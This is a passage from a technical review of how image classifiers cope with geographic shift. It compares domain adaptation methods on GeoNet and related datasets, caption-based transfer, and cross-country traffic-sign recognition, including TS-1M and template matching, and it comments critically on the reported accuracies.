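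$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\Big\|\frac1{n_S}\sum_{i=1}^{n_S}\psi(\varphi(x_i^S))-\frac1{n_T}\sum_{j=1}^{n_T}\psi(\varphi(x_j^T))\Big\|^2,$$

for $n_S$ source images and $n_T$ target images. The fixed function $\psi$ turns the features into a much longer list of numbers, chosen so that the averages also reflect the spread and shape of each set. In training, the network tries to keep both the classification error on source images and this distance small.

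Adversarial alignment uses a second network, the discriminator, to find the differences. The discriminator $D$ learns to tell from an image's features whether it comes from the source, while the main network learns features that make this difficult. If $g$ is the final layer and $\ell$ is the loss for wrong labels, training looks for

$$\min_{\varphi,\,g}\;\max_{D}\;\;\mathbb E_S\big[\ell(g(\varphi(x)),y)\big]+\lambda\Big(\mathbb E_S\big[\log D(\varphi(x))\big]+\mathbb E_T\big[\log(1-D(\varphi(x)))\big]\Big).$$

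The first term needs labels and uses only source images. The part in brackets needs only the origin of each image. When the discriminator can do no better than chance, the two sets of features are hard to tell apart.

In self-training, the network labels the target images, keeps the labels it is most confident about, and trains on them as if they were correct. It doesn't compare the source and target sets. The network can learn what the target versions of a category have in common if most of those labels are right, but training reinforces the errors if many are wrong.

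Matching source and target features can do harm when category frequencies differ between the two sets. In the earlier example of stadiums and stations, 90% of the source pictures show stadiums, but only 10% of the target pictures do. Suppose the network can already tell the two apart perfectly. To make the two sets of features match, it would have to give 90% of the target pictures stadium-like features, so at least 80% of the target pictures would be stations misclassified as stadiums. Real methods encourage a match without enforcing it, but they still push the network towards these errors.

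Design shift can also cause matching to align the wrong categories. Matching brings the source and target features closer together as a whole, without labels to show which target images belong to which source category. If the features of Asian oil lamps are closest to those of American bouquets, the easiest way to reduce the overall distance may be to move the lamps even closer to the bouquets.

### Eight methods on GeoNet

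The GeoNet team tested eight adaptation methods with ResNet-50. The table gives each method's accuracy on Asian images after training on labelled American images and unlabelled Asian ones. It also gives the share of the gap each method closed, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Method | Type | GeoPlaces (%) | Share of gap closed | GeoImNet (%) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
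| Unadapted | – | 36.27 | 0% | 36.98 | 0% |
| DANN | Adversarial | 29.58 | −50% | 32.88 | −18% |
| CDAN | Adversarial | 30.48 | −43% | 35.94 | −4% |
| MCC | Class-aware | 30.09 | −46% | 35.71 | −5% |
| MDD | Class-aware | 34.18 | −16% | 36.26 | −3% |
| SAFN | Non-adversarial | 32.50 | −28% | 32.40 | −20% |
| MCD | Non-adversarial | 33.49 | −21% | 25.60 | −49% |
| ToAlign | Newer alignment method | 29.86 | −48% | 32.13 | −21% |
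| MemSAC | Newer consistency method | 34.68 | −12% | 36.71 | −1% |
| Target-trained | – | 49.63 | 100% | 60.37 | 100% |

Every method did worse than the unadapted network, and the same was true when the team trained on Asian labels and tested in the United States. Many of these methods had worked well on DomainNet, a benchmark where, for example, a network trained on photographs has to recognise clip art or sketches of the same things. Kalluri and colleagues also found that mausoleums, assembly lines and kitchens had the largest drops on GeoPlaces before adaptation, and that the pattern across categories was much the same afterwards.

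Some of the losses are within sampling error, such as MemSAC's 0.27-point loss on GeoImNet, which has 9,636 test pictures. The team also used each method's recommended settings from earlier research without tuning them for GeoNet, so better results may be possible.

Differences in the methods' code add more uncertainty. Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024), in *UDA-Bench*, switched off the adaptation in the public code for several adaptation methods. The resulting networks should have been equally accurate, but their scores differed considerably. For example, one program used stronger augmentation on the source images, and another averaged its predictions over ten crops of each test image. The GeoNet tests also used each method's public code, so differences of a point or two may have nothing to do with adaptation, although differences in code could not easily explain a loss of six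 points.

A third part of GeoNet, GeoUniDA, covers the more realistic case in which some categories exist only in one region. The two regions share 62 categories, and each has 138 of its own. A network must recognise the shared categories and mark the rest as unknown, and its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on the two tasks. The best of three methods built for this problem scored 51.8, barely above the 50.2 of an unadapted network that marks low-confidence answers as unknown. That method recognised only 38.5% of the pictures in shared categories, compared with 70.7% for a target-trained network.

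### Homes and holiday photographs

Prabhu and colleagues had earlier obtained slightly better results on two smaller datasets. Dollar Street-DA has 58 categories of household objects, with North America and Europe as the source and Asia, Africa and South America as the target. GeoYFCC-DA has 68 categories of Flickr images, with North America as the source and Asia, South America and Australia as the target. The team averaged accuracy over categories, so common categories did not count for more.

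They tested MMD, DANN and two forms of self-training, SENTRY and selective self-training. SENTRY makes several randomly augmented copies of each unlabelled target picture and checks whether the network gives them all the same label. It treats agreement as a sign that the label is reliable, so it raises the network's confidence on pictures with consistent labels and lowers it on pictures with inconsistent ones. Selective self-training simply trains the network on its own labels for target pictures where its confidence is at least 90%.

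| Method | Dollar Street-DA (%) | Share of gap closed | GeoYFCC-DA (%) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 54.66 | 0% | 42.88 | 0% |
| MMD | 55.77 | 8% | 43.53 | 5% |
| DANN | 54.80 | 1% | 42.64 | −2% |
| SENTRY | 55.73 | 8% | 42.58 | −2% |
| Selective self-training | 58.71 | 31% | 45.22 | 17% |
| Target-trained | 67.73 | 100% | 56.78 | 100% |

SENTRY is the closest of these methods to ordinary augmentation, and its results show a limit of using augmented copies to check a label. The network's predictions can agree across the copies and still be wrong. If it mistakes an unfamiliar stove for a cupboard, it may well make the same mistake after a crop or a change of colour.

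Selective self-training clearly helped on Dollar Street-DA, where its gain of four points is far larger than the variation between the three training runs. Part of the gain may come from two other changes, which were not tested separately. Both forms of self-training also balanced the categories, using the network's guesses for the target pictures, and replaced the final layer with one that compares the direction of the features and ignores their size. SENTRY used these changes too and did much worse, so they can't be enough on their own to produce the gain.

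The shares probably overstate slightly how well the adaptation methods work, because those methods trained on all the target pictures, including the test pictures without their labels, while the target-trained network never saw the test pictures.

Prabhu and colleagues also checked which categories still caused problems after self-training. They grouped the pictures in each category by their features, which tended to separate brooms from vacuum cleaners, for example, and measured how much the mix of groups differed between source and target. Among the 40 categories with the largest differences in Dollar Street-DA, those whose mix differed more tended to fall further behind the target-trained network (the correlation was 0.44, and 0.39 on GeoYFCC-DA). This supports the idea that a changed mix of varieties causes errors, but most of the variation between categories must have other causes.

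### Newer networks and larger training sets

The GeoNet team also examined whether adaptation would be unnecessary for networks that had already learned from other large collections, including 400 million captioned images and 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. They trained these networks further on American images and tested them on Asian ones. The Instagram pictures helped considerably. Vision transformers, which relate distant parts of a picture from the first layer on, did better than a ResNet-50 of about the same size. But even the largest networks did much worse than versions trained on labelled Asian images. The further training on American images may have removed some of what the networks had learned about other places, so the result does not show how they would have done without it.

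The *UDA-Bench* experiments compared five kinds of network of similar size, all first trained on ImageNet. The table below gives their accuracies and drops after further training on American GeoPlaces images. The last column gives the drop between photographs and clip art for comparison.

| Network | United States (%) | Asia (%) | Drop, GeoPlaces (points) | Drop, photographs to clip art (points) |
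|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 57.17 | 36.12 | 21.05 | 37.01 |
| ResMLP | 58.99 | 38.11 | 20.88 | 36.06 |
| ConvNeXt | 60.39 | 40.30 | 20.09 | 33.57 |
| DeiT3 | 61.65 | 40.34 | 21.31 | 33.77 |
| Swin-V2 | 63.11 | 42.53 | 20.58 | 30.48 |

The newer networks perform better in both regions, but the geographic drop hardly changes. The same thing happened in the earlier example, where augmentation added two points on both designs. With clip art, Swin-V2 cut the drop by 6.5 points, so the newer networks perform better when the drawing style changes.

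On benchmarks without a change of country, Kalluri and colleagues found that adaptation helps these newer networks less than older ones. The best method gave a relative improvement in clip art accuracy of about 20% with ResNet-50, but only 7% with a Swin network. They also found that removing three quarters of the unlabelled target images lowered target accuracy by only about one percentage point. If the same holds for photographs from other countries, collecting more of them would improve these methods' accuracy very little.

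The finding that adaptation lowers accuracy on GeoNet depends on the network. *Tell, Don't Show!* (Kalluri, Majumder and Chandraker, 2024) reports results for six adaptation methods with ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer newer than ResNet-50. Five of the six improved accuracy on GeoImNet when adapting from the United States to Asia, by up to 4.3 points. ToAlign raised accuracy by 3.2 points with ViT-B, but had lowered it by 4.9 points with ResNet-50.

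On GeoPlaces, however, five of the six still lowered accuracy in Asia, by 2.0 to 3.8 points. Category frequencies seem to matter more on GeoPlaces, so this fits the explanation that matching features lowers accuracy when the frequencies differ. But when adapting from Asia to the United States, five of the six improved accuracy on GeoPlaces too, which the explanation would not predict.

### Transfer through captions

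*Tell, Don't Show!* proposes instead using the text that accompanies the target photographs. A description such as "my mother's kitchen in Osaka" may be easy to classify even if the kitchen looks unfamiliar. Between the United States and Asia, a text classifier lost 9.5 points and an image classifier lost 17.1.

The method, LaGTran, first trains a text classifier on the descriptions and labels of the source images. This classifier then assigns a label $\hat y$ to each target image from its description. Finally, an image classifier $h$ trains on both sets by minimising

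$$\mathbb E_S\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]+\mathbb E_T\big[\ell(h(x),\hat y)\big].$$

This method is a form of self-training in which the labels come from text instead of the image network's own predictions, so the network can learn from images it would have mislabelled. Once trained, the classifier needs only the image.

The table compares this with other approaches. TextMatch labels each target image with the category name closest in meaning to its description, without learning from the source descriptions, and then trains an image classifier in the same way. PMTrans had the best average result of the methods that used only images. CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, a seven-billion-parameter model that takes images and text as input, were not trained on GeoNet. The last column shows results on American test images, with Asia as the source for methods that use a source region.

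| Method | GeoImNet, Asia (%) | GeoPlaces, Asia (%) | GeoPlaces, United States (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted ViT-B | 52.46 | 44.90 | 36.85 |
| PMTrans | 56.76 | 46.18 | 40.33 |
| CLIP | 49.84 | 43.41 | 54.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 52.98 | 50.85 | 54.11 |
| TextMatch | 49.68 | 53.06 | 50.11 |
| LaGTran | 63.67 | 56.14 | 57.02 |
| LAGUNA | 67.39 | 61.15 | 63.51 |

LaGTran gains about 11 points in Asia, much more than any method that uses only images. It beat PMTrans with descriptions for only 20% of the images. The study gives no accuracy for a ViT-B trained on labelled Asian images, so the share of the gap that LaGTran closes is unknown. Comparing LaGTran with the target-trained ResNet-50 would mix the effect of the method with that of the better network.

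Calling these target images unlabelled is also questionable, because their descriptions include the photographers' tags, and the Asian GeoPlaces training set contains only pictures whose tags match a category name. The tags therefore contain the labels that the experiment is supposed to withhold, though sometimes in another language. Kalluri and colleagues included TextMatch partly to check whether such direct clues explain LaGTran's gains. On GeoPlaces in Asia, TextMatch gained 8.2 points over the unadapted network, nearly three quarters of LaGTran's gain. On GeoImNet, TextMatch scored 2.8 points below the unadapted network while LaGTran scored 11.2 points above it, so what the text classifier learned from the source descriptions mattered there.

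LAGUNA, the method in the last row, comes from Diko, Furnari and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Guided Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. It also uses text to label the target images, but it allows the same category to have different features in the two regions. A language model turns each category name into a list of numbers $a_k$, called an anchor. The position of any description $v$ is then its similarity to each anchor:

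$$r(v)=\big[\cos(v,a_1),\dots,\cos(v,a_K)\big].$$

The image network learns separate anchors for source and target images, and is trained to make each image's similarities to its own region's anchors match the similarities in the text. An Asian candle can therefore have different features from an American one, as long as it relates to lamps, bouquets and other categories in the same way. This suits design shift better than forcing the two candles to have similar features.

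The team built up the method in steps on GeoImNet. Accuracy averaged over the two directions was 63.2% with text labels alone and 65.2% when the regions shared learned anchors. Separate anchors, which allow for differences between regions, raised it by about two more points to 67.1%, and the full method reached 68.7%. Because LAGUNA uses the same web text as LaGTran, the problem with tags also applies to its GeoPlaces result.

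Diko and colleagues also point out that LAGUNA does better than Qwen2.5-VL and four similar models, although it is about a hundred times smaller. However, those models chose among hundreds of category names without any examples from GeoNet, and larger current models might do better. Caption-based methods also did better on GeoUniDA, where some categories exist in only one region. LaGTran scored 61.2 and LAGUNA 64.4, compared with 51.8 for the best earlier method.

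All of this depends on useful text, and many photographs have no tags or captions. A captioning model can write some, but these GeoNet results use text from the web. A captioning model trained mostly on Western pictures might misdescribe an unfamiliar stove, as an image classifier would.

### Measuring the distance between countries

A team with labelled images from several countries could also choose the ones most like the target. *OT on the Map* tests whether unlabelled images can guide that choice. It measures the distance between two countries by optimal transport, which pairs pictures from one country with pictures from the other to minimise the total difference within pairs. Suppose a single number describes each picture, and one country has pictures at 0 and 1 and the other at 0 and 3. Pairing 0 with 0 and 1 with 3 gives an average difference of 1, while the other pairing gives 2,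 so the distance between the countries is 1.

The researchers used features from a ResNet-50 to compare pictures. For each pair of countries, they then trained one network on the source country and another on the target country, tested both on the target, and calculated the relative loss

$$\Delta=\frac{A_T-A_T^{*}}{A_T^{*}}\times100\%.$$

On GeoYFCC, which covers 62 countries, losses were generally larger between countries that were further apart by this measure, with a rank correlation of 0.71. For distance on the map, the correlation was 0.42. GeoCLIP, which turns coordinates into features learned from geotagged photographs, gave a correlation of 0.70 without any images from the countries being compared. Combining it with the image features gave 0.74.

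The same measures were much less predictive on GeoDE, where the correlation was 0.34 for image features and 0.38 for the combination. GeoDE's strict rules for photographs may leave smaller differences between countries to predict. Some of the losses on either dataset may also have little to do with how similar two countries look, because a country with few images or poor labels is a bad source for any target.

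In a further test on GeoYFCC, a program chose one, two or five source countries whose pictures together were closest to those of China, Brazil or the United States. Networks trained on 2,000 labelled images from the chosen countries did better than those trained on as many from randomly chosen countries. For Brazil, the choices based on GeoCLIP included Argentina and Colombia but also France and Portugal. For the United States, Canada was the nearest country by every measure, and using five source countries gave worse results than using fewer. Training on the selected countries did not always beat training on a sample from all available countries, so distance is a useful guide when labels are scarce, but a varied training set can be just as good.

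## Traffic signs under different national designs

Governments publish a standard picture and a fixed meaning for each road sign, so an experiment can swap one country's picture for another's and keep everything else the same. With candles and kitchens, researchers have to work out from photographs how designs differ between regions.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking*, count 83 countries that have signed the Vienna Convention, a treaty with more than 300 kinds of sign. Signs differ visibly even among these countries, and more so elsewhere. Warning signs are triangles with a red border in Germany and Austria, but yellow diamonds in the United States. The German no-overtaking sign shows two cars side by side inside a red ring, while the American one is a white rectangle with the words "Do not pass". Many countries also write "stop" in their own language.

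Other differences are much smaller. A driver from Austria or Germany would understand the other country's signs at once, but some pictograms differ in detail. Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021) took both countries' current pictograms from official web pages for *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*. The sign that bans trucks with trailers shows the whole truck in Germany but only a small part of it in Austria. On Austria's pedestrian-crossing sign, the zebra stripes are so thin that they vanish in a poor image.

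### Austrian and German pictograms

Maletzky and colleagues tested whether a neural network would cope as well. They used 24 signs (18 prohibitions and six warnings) in three designs: the current Austrian one, the German one, and a proposed Austrian redesign meant to be easier for people to read. They cut 14 signs out of photographs of Austrian highways, and a program replaced the pictogram on each with the ones being tested. It then made 250 degraded copies of every picture by lowering the resolution and adding one of ten effects, such as noise, blur or rain.

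Matching pictures in the three sets differ only in the pictogram, and any rain appears in the same places. The training and test pictures come from different original photographs. The team trained a small ResNet and a network by Li and Wang that had the best published result on a German sign benchmark. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Li–Wang | ResNet |
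|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian | Austrian | 98.89 | 98.48 |
| German | German | 98.85 | 98.23 |
| Redesign | Redesign | 98.68 | 98.45 |
| Austrian | German | 83.94 | 80.43 |
| German | Austrian | 82.03 | 77.26 |
| Austrian | Redesign | 80.18 | 77.76 |
| German | Redesign | 77.35 | 72.82 |
| Redesign | German | 75.33 | 74.24 |

Each design is about equally easy for a network that has trained on it. For the Li–Wang network trained on Austrian signs and tested on German ones, the drop splits into

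$$98.89-83.94=(98.89-98.85)+(98.85-83.94)=0.04+14.91 .$$

Almost all of it comes from the change in design. The true figure may be slightly higher, because one of the 24 "German" signs is a copy of the Austrian one.

A few signs cause much of the loss. The Li–Wang network trained on German signs recognised only 1.13% of Austrian signs banning trucks with trailers, often mistaking them for the sign that bans all trucks. Since the 24 signs are equally common, this one accounts for about four points of a 17-point gap. The team also mapped which parts of the picture influenced the output. On the sign that warns of wrong-way drivers, the networks relied on two of the three cars, which are enough to tell it from the other 23 signs, and made little use of the third car and the arrow. A network that learns only what separates the pictograms in its training set may easily depend on a detail that another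 country draws differently, though the team stresses that such maps can't prove this.

Every network in the study trained on images altered with noise, blur and rain, so the study has no run without augmentation. But some networks trained on one range of image resolutions and others on all five, which gave the second group five times as many altered copies of the same few photographs. Based on the published accuracies, training on all five ranges removed about half of the errors on the training country's signs. It removed 9% to 22% of the errors on the other country's signs, where accuracy was still 15 to 21 percentage points lower.

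Training on a second design helped somewhat more. The Li–Wang network scored 80.18% on the redesign after training on Austrian signs alone and 85.48% after training on both Austrian and German signs, which closed 29% of the gap. Training on all three designs raised the score to 98.30% and closed 98% of the gap.

### Ten datasets and 46 shared signs

Real photographs from different countries also differ in cameras, streets and weather. The main obstacle for *TSCLIP* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) was that existing datasets used different category lists. The team combined ten of these datasets, nine from single countries and one from around the world, and kept 46 categories that many countries share. The combined dataset has about 191,000 images. No single source dataset covers all 46 categories, so the team trained each model on two datasets and tested it on the other eight.

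TSCLIP is also the name of their method. It starts from CLIP and trains it further on sign photographs paired with descriptions of the sign, its surroundings and its rule. After each pass through the training data, it mixes the new weights $\theta_{\text{train}}$ with CLIP's original ones $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\beta\,\theta_0+(1-\beta)\,\theta_{\text{train}} .$$

The share $\beta$ tends to shrink as training goes on. The aim is to train CLIP to recognize the signs without losing what it had already learned about other kinds of image.

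The table gives accuracies as unweighted averages over the eight test sets. The published averages weight the test sets by size, but those for the second pair don't match the results for each country.

| Model | Trained on China and Slovenia (%) | Trained on Russia and the United States (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 52.9 | 62.2 |
| Swin-T | 59.6 | 64.6 |
| CLIP without sign training | 20.6 | 23.6 |
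| CLIP with ordinary further training | 71.7 | 82.4 |
| TSCLIP | 76.3 | 84.3 |

Most of TSCLIP's advantage over ResNet-50 comes from starting with CLIP. Its descriptions and weight mixing add two to five points over ordinary fine-tuning. Models trained on Chinese and Slovenian signs did worst on American signs, where ResNet-50 reached 21.2% accuracy and TSCLIP reached 53.7%. The results don't include accuracy on signs from the training countries or a model trained on signs from the target country, so they can't show how much of the loss comes from differences in sign design.

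### TS-1M

*Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes TS-1M, a far larger collection that much the same team built later. It has 1,267,558 images in 454 categories from public datasets and other internet sources. To merge the category lists, the team compared the signs' pictures and meanings. They combined equivalent categories but kept signs separate if they differed in number, direction, vehicle type or function.

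For each of ten test datasets, they trained every model again without the images that would make the test too easy. If $D$ is the whole training set, $S_t$ the part that comes from test dataset $t$, and $R_t$ the images from the same region in other sources, the model trains on

$$D^{(-t)}=D\setminus(S_t\cup R_t).$$

For example, a model tested on the Chinese dataset was not trained on that dataset or on Chinese signs from any other. But for models tested on the worldwide dataset, the team left only that dataset out of training.

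The table gives the accuracy of all 19 models in percent. The supervised models were pretrained on ImageNet with labels, the self-supervised models on ImageNet without labels, and the vision-language models on images and text. The last column averages accuracy across the datasets, weighted by their number of test images.

| Family | Model | China | Germany | Iran | Turkey | Poland | Belgium | Russia | World | Slovenia | US | Average |
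|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ResNet-50 | 92.6 | 94.9 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 84.6 | 95.1 | 93.1 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 89.0 |
| Supervised | ResNet-101 | 93.9 | 94.9 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 85.6 | 95.0 | 93.1 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 93.3 | 89.8 |
| Supervised | ResNeXt-50 | 93.7 | 94.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 85.6 | 95.5 | 93.5 | 86.4 | 91.1 | 95.1 | 90.9 |
| Supervised | ShuffleNetV2 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 86.5 | 94.5 | 93.7 | 82.7 | 83.4 | 92.6 | 88.6 |
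| Supervised | MobileNetV3 | 92.9 | 94.5 | 91.7 | 91.4 | 85.3 | 94.0 | 93.2 | 84.7 | 83.9 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| Supervised | EfficientNetV2 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 91.8 | 85.9 | 95.6 | 94.1 | 85.5 | 89.5 | 94.3 | 90.4 |
| Supervised | MobileViT | 93.8 | 94.6 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 85.5 | 94.2 | 93.6 | 84.1 | 86.0 | 93.2 | 89.3 |
| Supervised | EdgeNeXt | 93.4 | 94.2 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 84.7 | 94.9 | 94.2 | 86.1 | 89.3 | 93.7 | 90.3 |
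| Supervised | ViT-B | 91.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 91.1 | 85.5 | 94.9 | 93.3 | 84.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 88.6 |
| Supervised | ConvNeXt | 94.4 | 94.4 | 91.9 | 93.0 | 86.2 | 95.3 | 94.3 | 87.1 | 93.0 | 95.2 | 91.4 |
| Self-supervised | MAE | 93.2 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 87.6 |
| Self-supervised | SimMIM | 93.6 | 94.3 | 92.0 | 91.1 | 88.1 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 86.3 | 92.1 | 94.1 | 90.8 |
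| Self-supervised | DINO | 92.7 | 94.8 | 92.6 | 91.3 | 86.5 | 95.2 | 93.9 | 81.0 | 89.5 | 92.6 | 88.4 |
| Self-supervised | MoCoV3 | 93.8 | 94.1 | 91.8 | 93.3 | 85.5 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 86.6 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 90.6 |
| Self-supervised | SimCLR | 93.9 | 95.0 | 92.0 | 93.0 | 87.0 | 95.9 | 93.3 | 85.8 | 88.4 | 93.7 | 90.4 |
| Vision-language | CLIP | 95.0 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 97.7 | 97.2 | 96.2 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.4 | 95.5 | 93.5 |
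| Vision-language | BLIP | 93.0 | 94.0 | 91.2 | 90.3 | 86.2 | 93.4 | 93.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| Vision-language | BLIP-2 | 92.1 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 94.6 | 88.6 | 95.6 | 93.9 | 86.2 | 91.4 | 91.8 | 90.0 |
| Vision-language | LLaVA | 90.7 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 95.7 | 95.2 | 91.8 | 87.4 | 91.9 | 91.7 | 90.4 |

These accuracies are much higher than in the TSCLIP tests. ResNet-50 recognises 90.7% of the American signs without American training images, compared with 21.2% after training on China and Slovenia. The two tests differ in their categories and training settings, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the most obvious difference is that the network here trained on signs from many countries. One of those countries may well use a design close to the target's, which would help much as the second design did in the Austrian-German study.

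The strictness of the test depends on what counts as a "region". In the team's list of sources, a region is usually a single country. If the exclusions follow that list, a model tested on Germany still trains on Belgian, Polish and Slovenian signs, many of which look almost the same as German ones. That would suit a developer who has data from neighbouring countries, but it is a weaker test of how a model would perform in a country with unfamiliar signs.

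CLIP is the best model on nine of the ten datasets. On the ordinary TS-1M test, where training covers all regions, it scores 95.3%, only 1.8 points above its average across the ten datasets. For ResNet-50 the difference is 3.6 points. The test images differ between the two cases, so these are only rough estimates of the accuracy drop.

Learning from text can't be the whole reason for CLIP's lead, because BLIP and BLIP-2 also learned from text, and the corresponding differences for them are 4.5 and 4.3 points. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the models differ in architecture, earlier training data and method of adaptation. The exclusions apply only to the training on signs, so CLIP may have seen signs from the target countries among its web images.

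The share of the gap that augmentation closes is unknown because the published results for models trained on all regions are not broken down by country. Those models were trained on signs from the target countries, so their accuracy on each dataset would provide the missing comparison.

### Augmentation in TS-1M

TS-1M already includes about 293,000 augmented copies alongside roughly 975,000 original images. Of the copies, 40% have geometric changes such as rotations, flips and shifts; 40% have changes in brightness, contrast or saturation; and 20% have blur or noise. The copies of each photograph stay together in either the training set or the test set, so the test set also contains altered images.

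All 19 models were trained on augmented copies, so the effect of augmentation can't be measured from these results. Testing it would take little computing time for the smaller networks. ResNet-50 takes about 0.09 hours per pass through the full training set on four graphics processors, and the team made 40 passes. Ten new training runs without the copies, one for each test dataset, would take about 36 hours.

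### When an alteration changes the sign

The team restricted the geometric changes for each category to those that preserved the sign's meaning. Ordinary augmentation programs don't apply this restriction. For example, mirroring a "no left turn" sign produces a "no right turn" sign, which TS-1M treats as a separate category.

Suppose "no left turn" and "no right turn" signs are equally common, and a program flips a random half of the training images horizontally without changing their labels. Half of the images that show a left arrow are then unflipped signs labelled "no left turn", and the other half are flipped signs labelled "no right turn". The network can do no better than guess between the two labels. More training images would not help, because half of the labels would still be wrong for the arrow shown.

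Flipping a picture of a sign can change the sign's meaning, but for some signs this can be fixed by changing the label too. Let $m$ be the flip and $\sigma$ a table that gives the category of each mirrored sign. For a picture $x$ with label $y$, the correct training pair after flipping is $(m(x),\sigma(y))$. Symmetrical signs keep their label, so $\sigma(y)=y$, while "no left turn" and "no right turn" swap labels. Signs with words and most signs with numbers have no entry in the table, because their mirror images are not real signs.

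Even a flip that preserves a sign's meaning can remove a useful clue. On current Austrian signs, the motorcycle faces the opposite way from the moped. A network trained on flipped copies would learn to ignore direction and have to tell the two apart some other way. Maletzky and colleagues avoided this by flipping the photographs before inserting the pictograms, so only the scene was mirrored.

Rotation can do similar damage. An arrow for "straight ahead" becomes "turn right" after a clockwise quarter turn, although a tilt of a few degrees is harmless. Colour can also carry meaning. In the United States, yellow diamonds warn of ordinary hazards and orange ones of temporary hazards around roadworks. A small shift in hue can turn one into the other, which matters if the classifier has separate categories for them. The colour changes the TS-1M team lists alter brightness, contrast and saturation,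 but not hue.

### Matching a photograph to the official template

A classifier can also use the target country's official sign pictures, called templates, without any training photographs from there. The simplest method compares features. If $\varphi(x)$ are a network's features for the photograph and $\varphi(\tau_c)$ its features for the template of category $c$, the answer is

$$\hat y=\arg\max_c\,\cos\big(\varphi(x),\varphi(\tau_c)\big).$$

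A classifier that matches each sign to the nearest template needs only a new set of templates when it moves to another country. But templates are clean drawings, while real signs may be faded, tilted or half hidden by a tree. These differences also affect the features, so the nearest template may be the wrong one.

Gan and colleagues use text to make photographed signs easier to compare with templates. In their method, Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking, a model that accepts images and text, such as GPT-4o, describes the shape, colour and composition of each template once. It also describes the differences between pairs of signs that experts consider easy to confuse. To identify a sign, the model receives the cropped photograph and these descriptions. If the full road picture is available, the model first describes the scene and suggests ten possible answers.

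The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent. The feature-matching column shows results for an earlier method by the same group. For the German and Belgian datasets, the full method leaves out the scene description because they contain only cropped signs.

| Test signs | Feature matching | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with template descriptions | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 56 | 89 | 92 | 93 |
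| Belgium | 67 | 83 | 86 | 88 |
| China | 12 | 74 | 93 | 97 |
| Sapporo, Japan | 42 | 57 | 86 | 89 |
| Yokohama, Japan | 27 | 49 | 82 | 85 |

Template descriptions provide most of the gain, and they help far more in China and Japan than in Germany and Belgium, as one would expect if GPT-4o already knew European designs well. But some of the gain in Japan probably comes simply from explaining category names such as "No turns 6" and "Crosswalk B", which nobody could match to a picture without being told what they mean.

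The tests are also small. *Cross-domain Few-shot In-context Learning for Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier version of the same approach, without the scene descriptions or the comparisons of similar signs, on 68 images from Sapporo and 33 from Yokohama. At an accuracy of 85%, 33 images give a standard error of about six points. The earlier version scored 93% in Yokohama, while the later, more elaborate one scored 85%. The gains of more than 30 points over GPT-4o alone are too large to be chance, but differences of a few points between versions mean little.

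### Signs that exist in only one country

These methods are easiest to test on signs that share a meaning but differ in design, like the two pedestrian-crossing signs. The source photographs then have the correct label, even though the design they show differs from the target country's. Altering the Austrian sign to look more like the German one could help, as could using a network that relies less on small details.

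Four of the 24 Austrian signs in the study by Maletzky and colleagues do not exist in Germany, so the team had to make or borrow German versions. The warning about wrong-way drivers is particular to Austria. A classifier trained on German photographs has no images with that label, and augmentation cannot supply any, because every altered copy keeps the label of its source, even if a random distortion happens to produce the Austrian pictogram.

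This limits accuracy. If a share $u$ of the target images belongs to categories with no training images, a classifier that can only choose among its training categories cannot score above $1-u$. The TSCLIP dataset mostly avoids the problem by keeping only widely shared categories. TS-1M includes signs found in few countries, but Zhao and colleagues do not report how many test images belong to categories that the exclusions remove from training. For the American signs, the share is at most about 5%, because ConvNeXt, which chooses from a fixed list, scored 95.2% on them.

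The limit is looser for Poland, where no supervised or self-supervised model scored above 88.1% but CLIP reached 97.2%. CLIP compares each image with the category names, so it could in principle recognise a sign from its name without having trained on photographs of it. That might explain its lead, although BLIP also compares images with names and scored only 86.2%.

A few labelled photographs may be enough for many of these signs. In the ordinary TS-1M test, ResNet-50 recognised 83.8% of the signs in categories with fewer than 40 test images. Given the ratio of training to test images, these categories have fewer than about 180 training images each, including altered copies.

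Some signs look the same in two countries but mean different things. A red ring around the number 50 means 50 miles an hour in Britain and 50 kilometres an hour in France. This is concept shift, and neither a template nor more photographs can resolve it unless the classifier also takes the country as an input.

For signs that exist only in the target country, the official template supplies both the picture and the label. Maletzky and colleagues suggest inserting new pictograms into existing photographs to train a classifier before the real signs go up. Their network recognised 98.30% of the redesigned Austrian signs after this training, but the same program generated the training and test pictures, so the network's accuracy on real signs is unknown.

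## Augmentation built for the difference: pasted backgrounds and generated images

Maletzky and colleagues pasted a new pictogram into an old photograph of an Austrian sign, changing only the feature they knew would differ. This approach is called targeted augmentation. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it works better than standard augmentation on photographs from wildlife cameras.

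The iWildCam dataset contains pictures from cameras that each stay in one place and photograph whatever passes, including cameras in the dry savannas of Kenya and the forests of Guatemala. A classifier has to assign each picture to one of 182 categories, which cover the animal species and empty pictures. It trains on 129,809 pictures from 243 cameras and is tested on pictures from other cameras.

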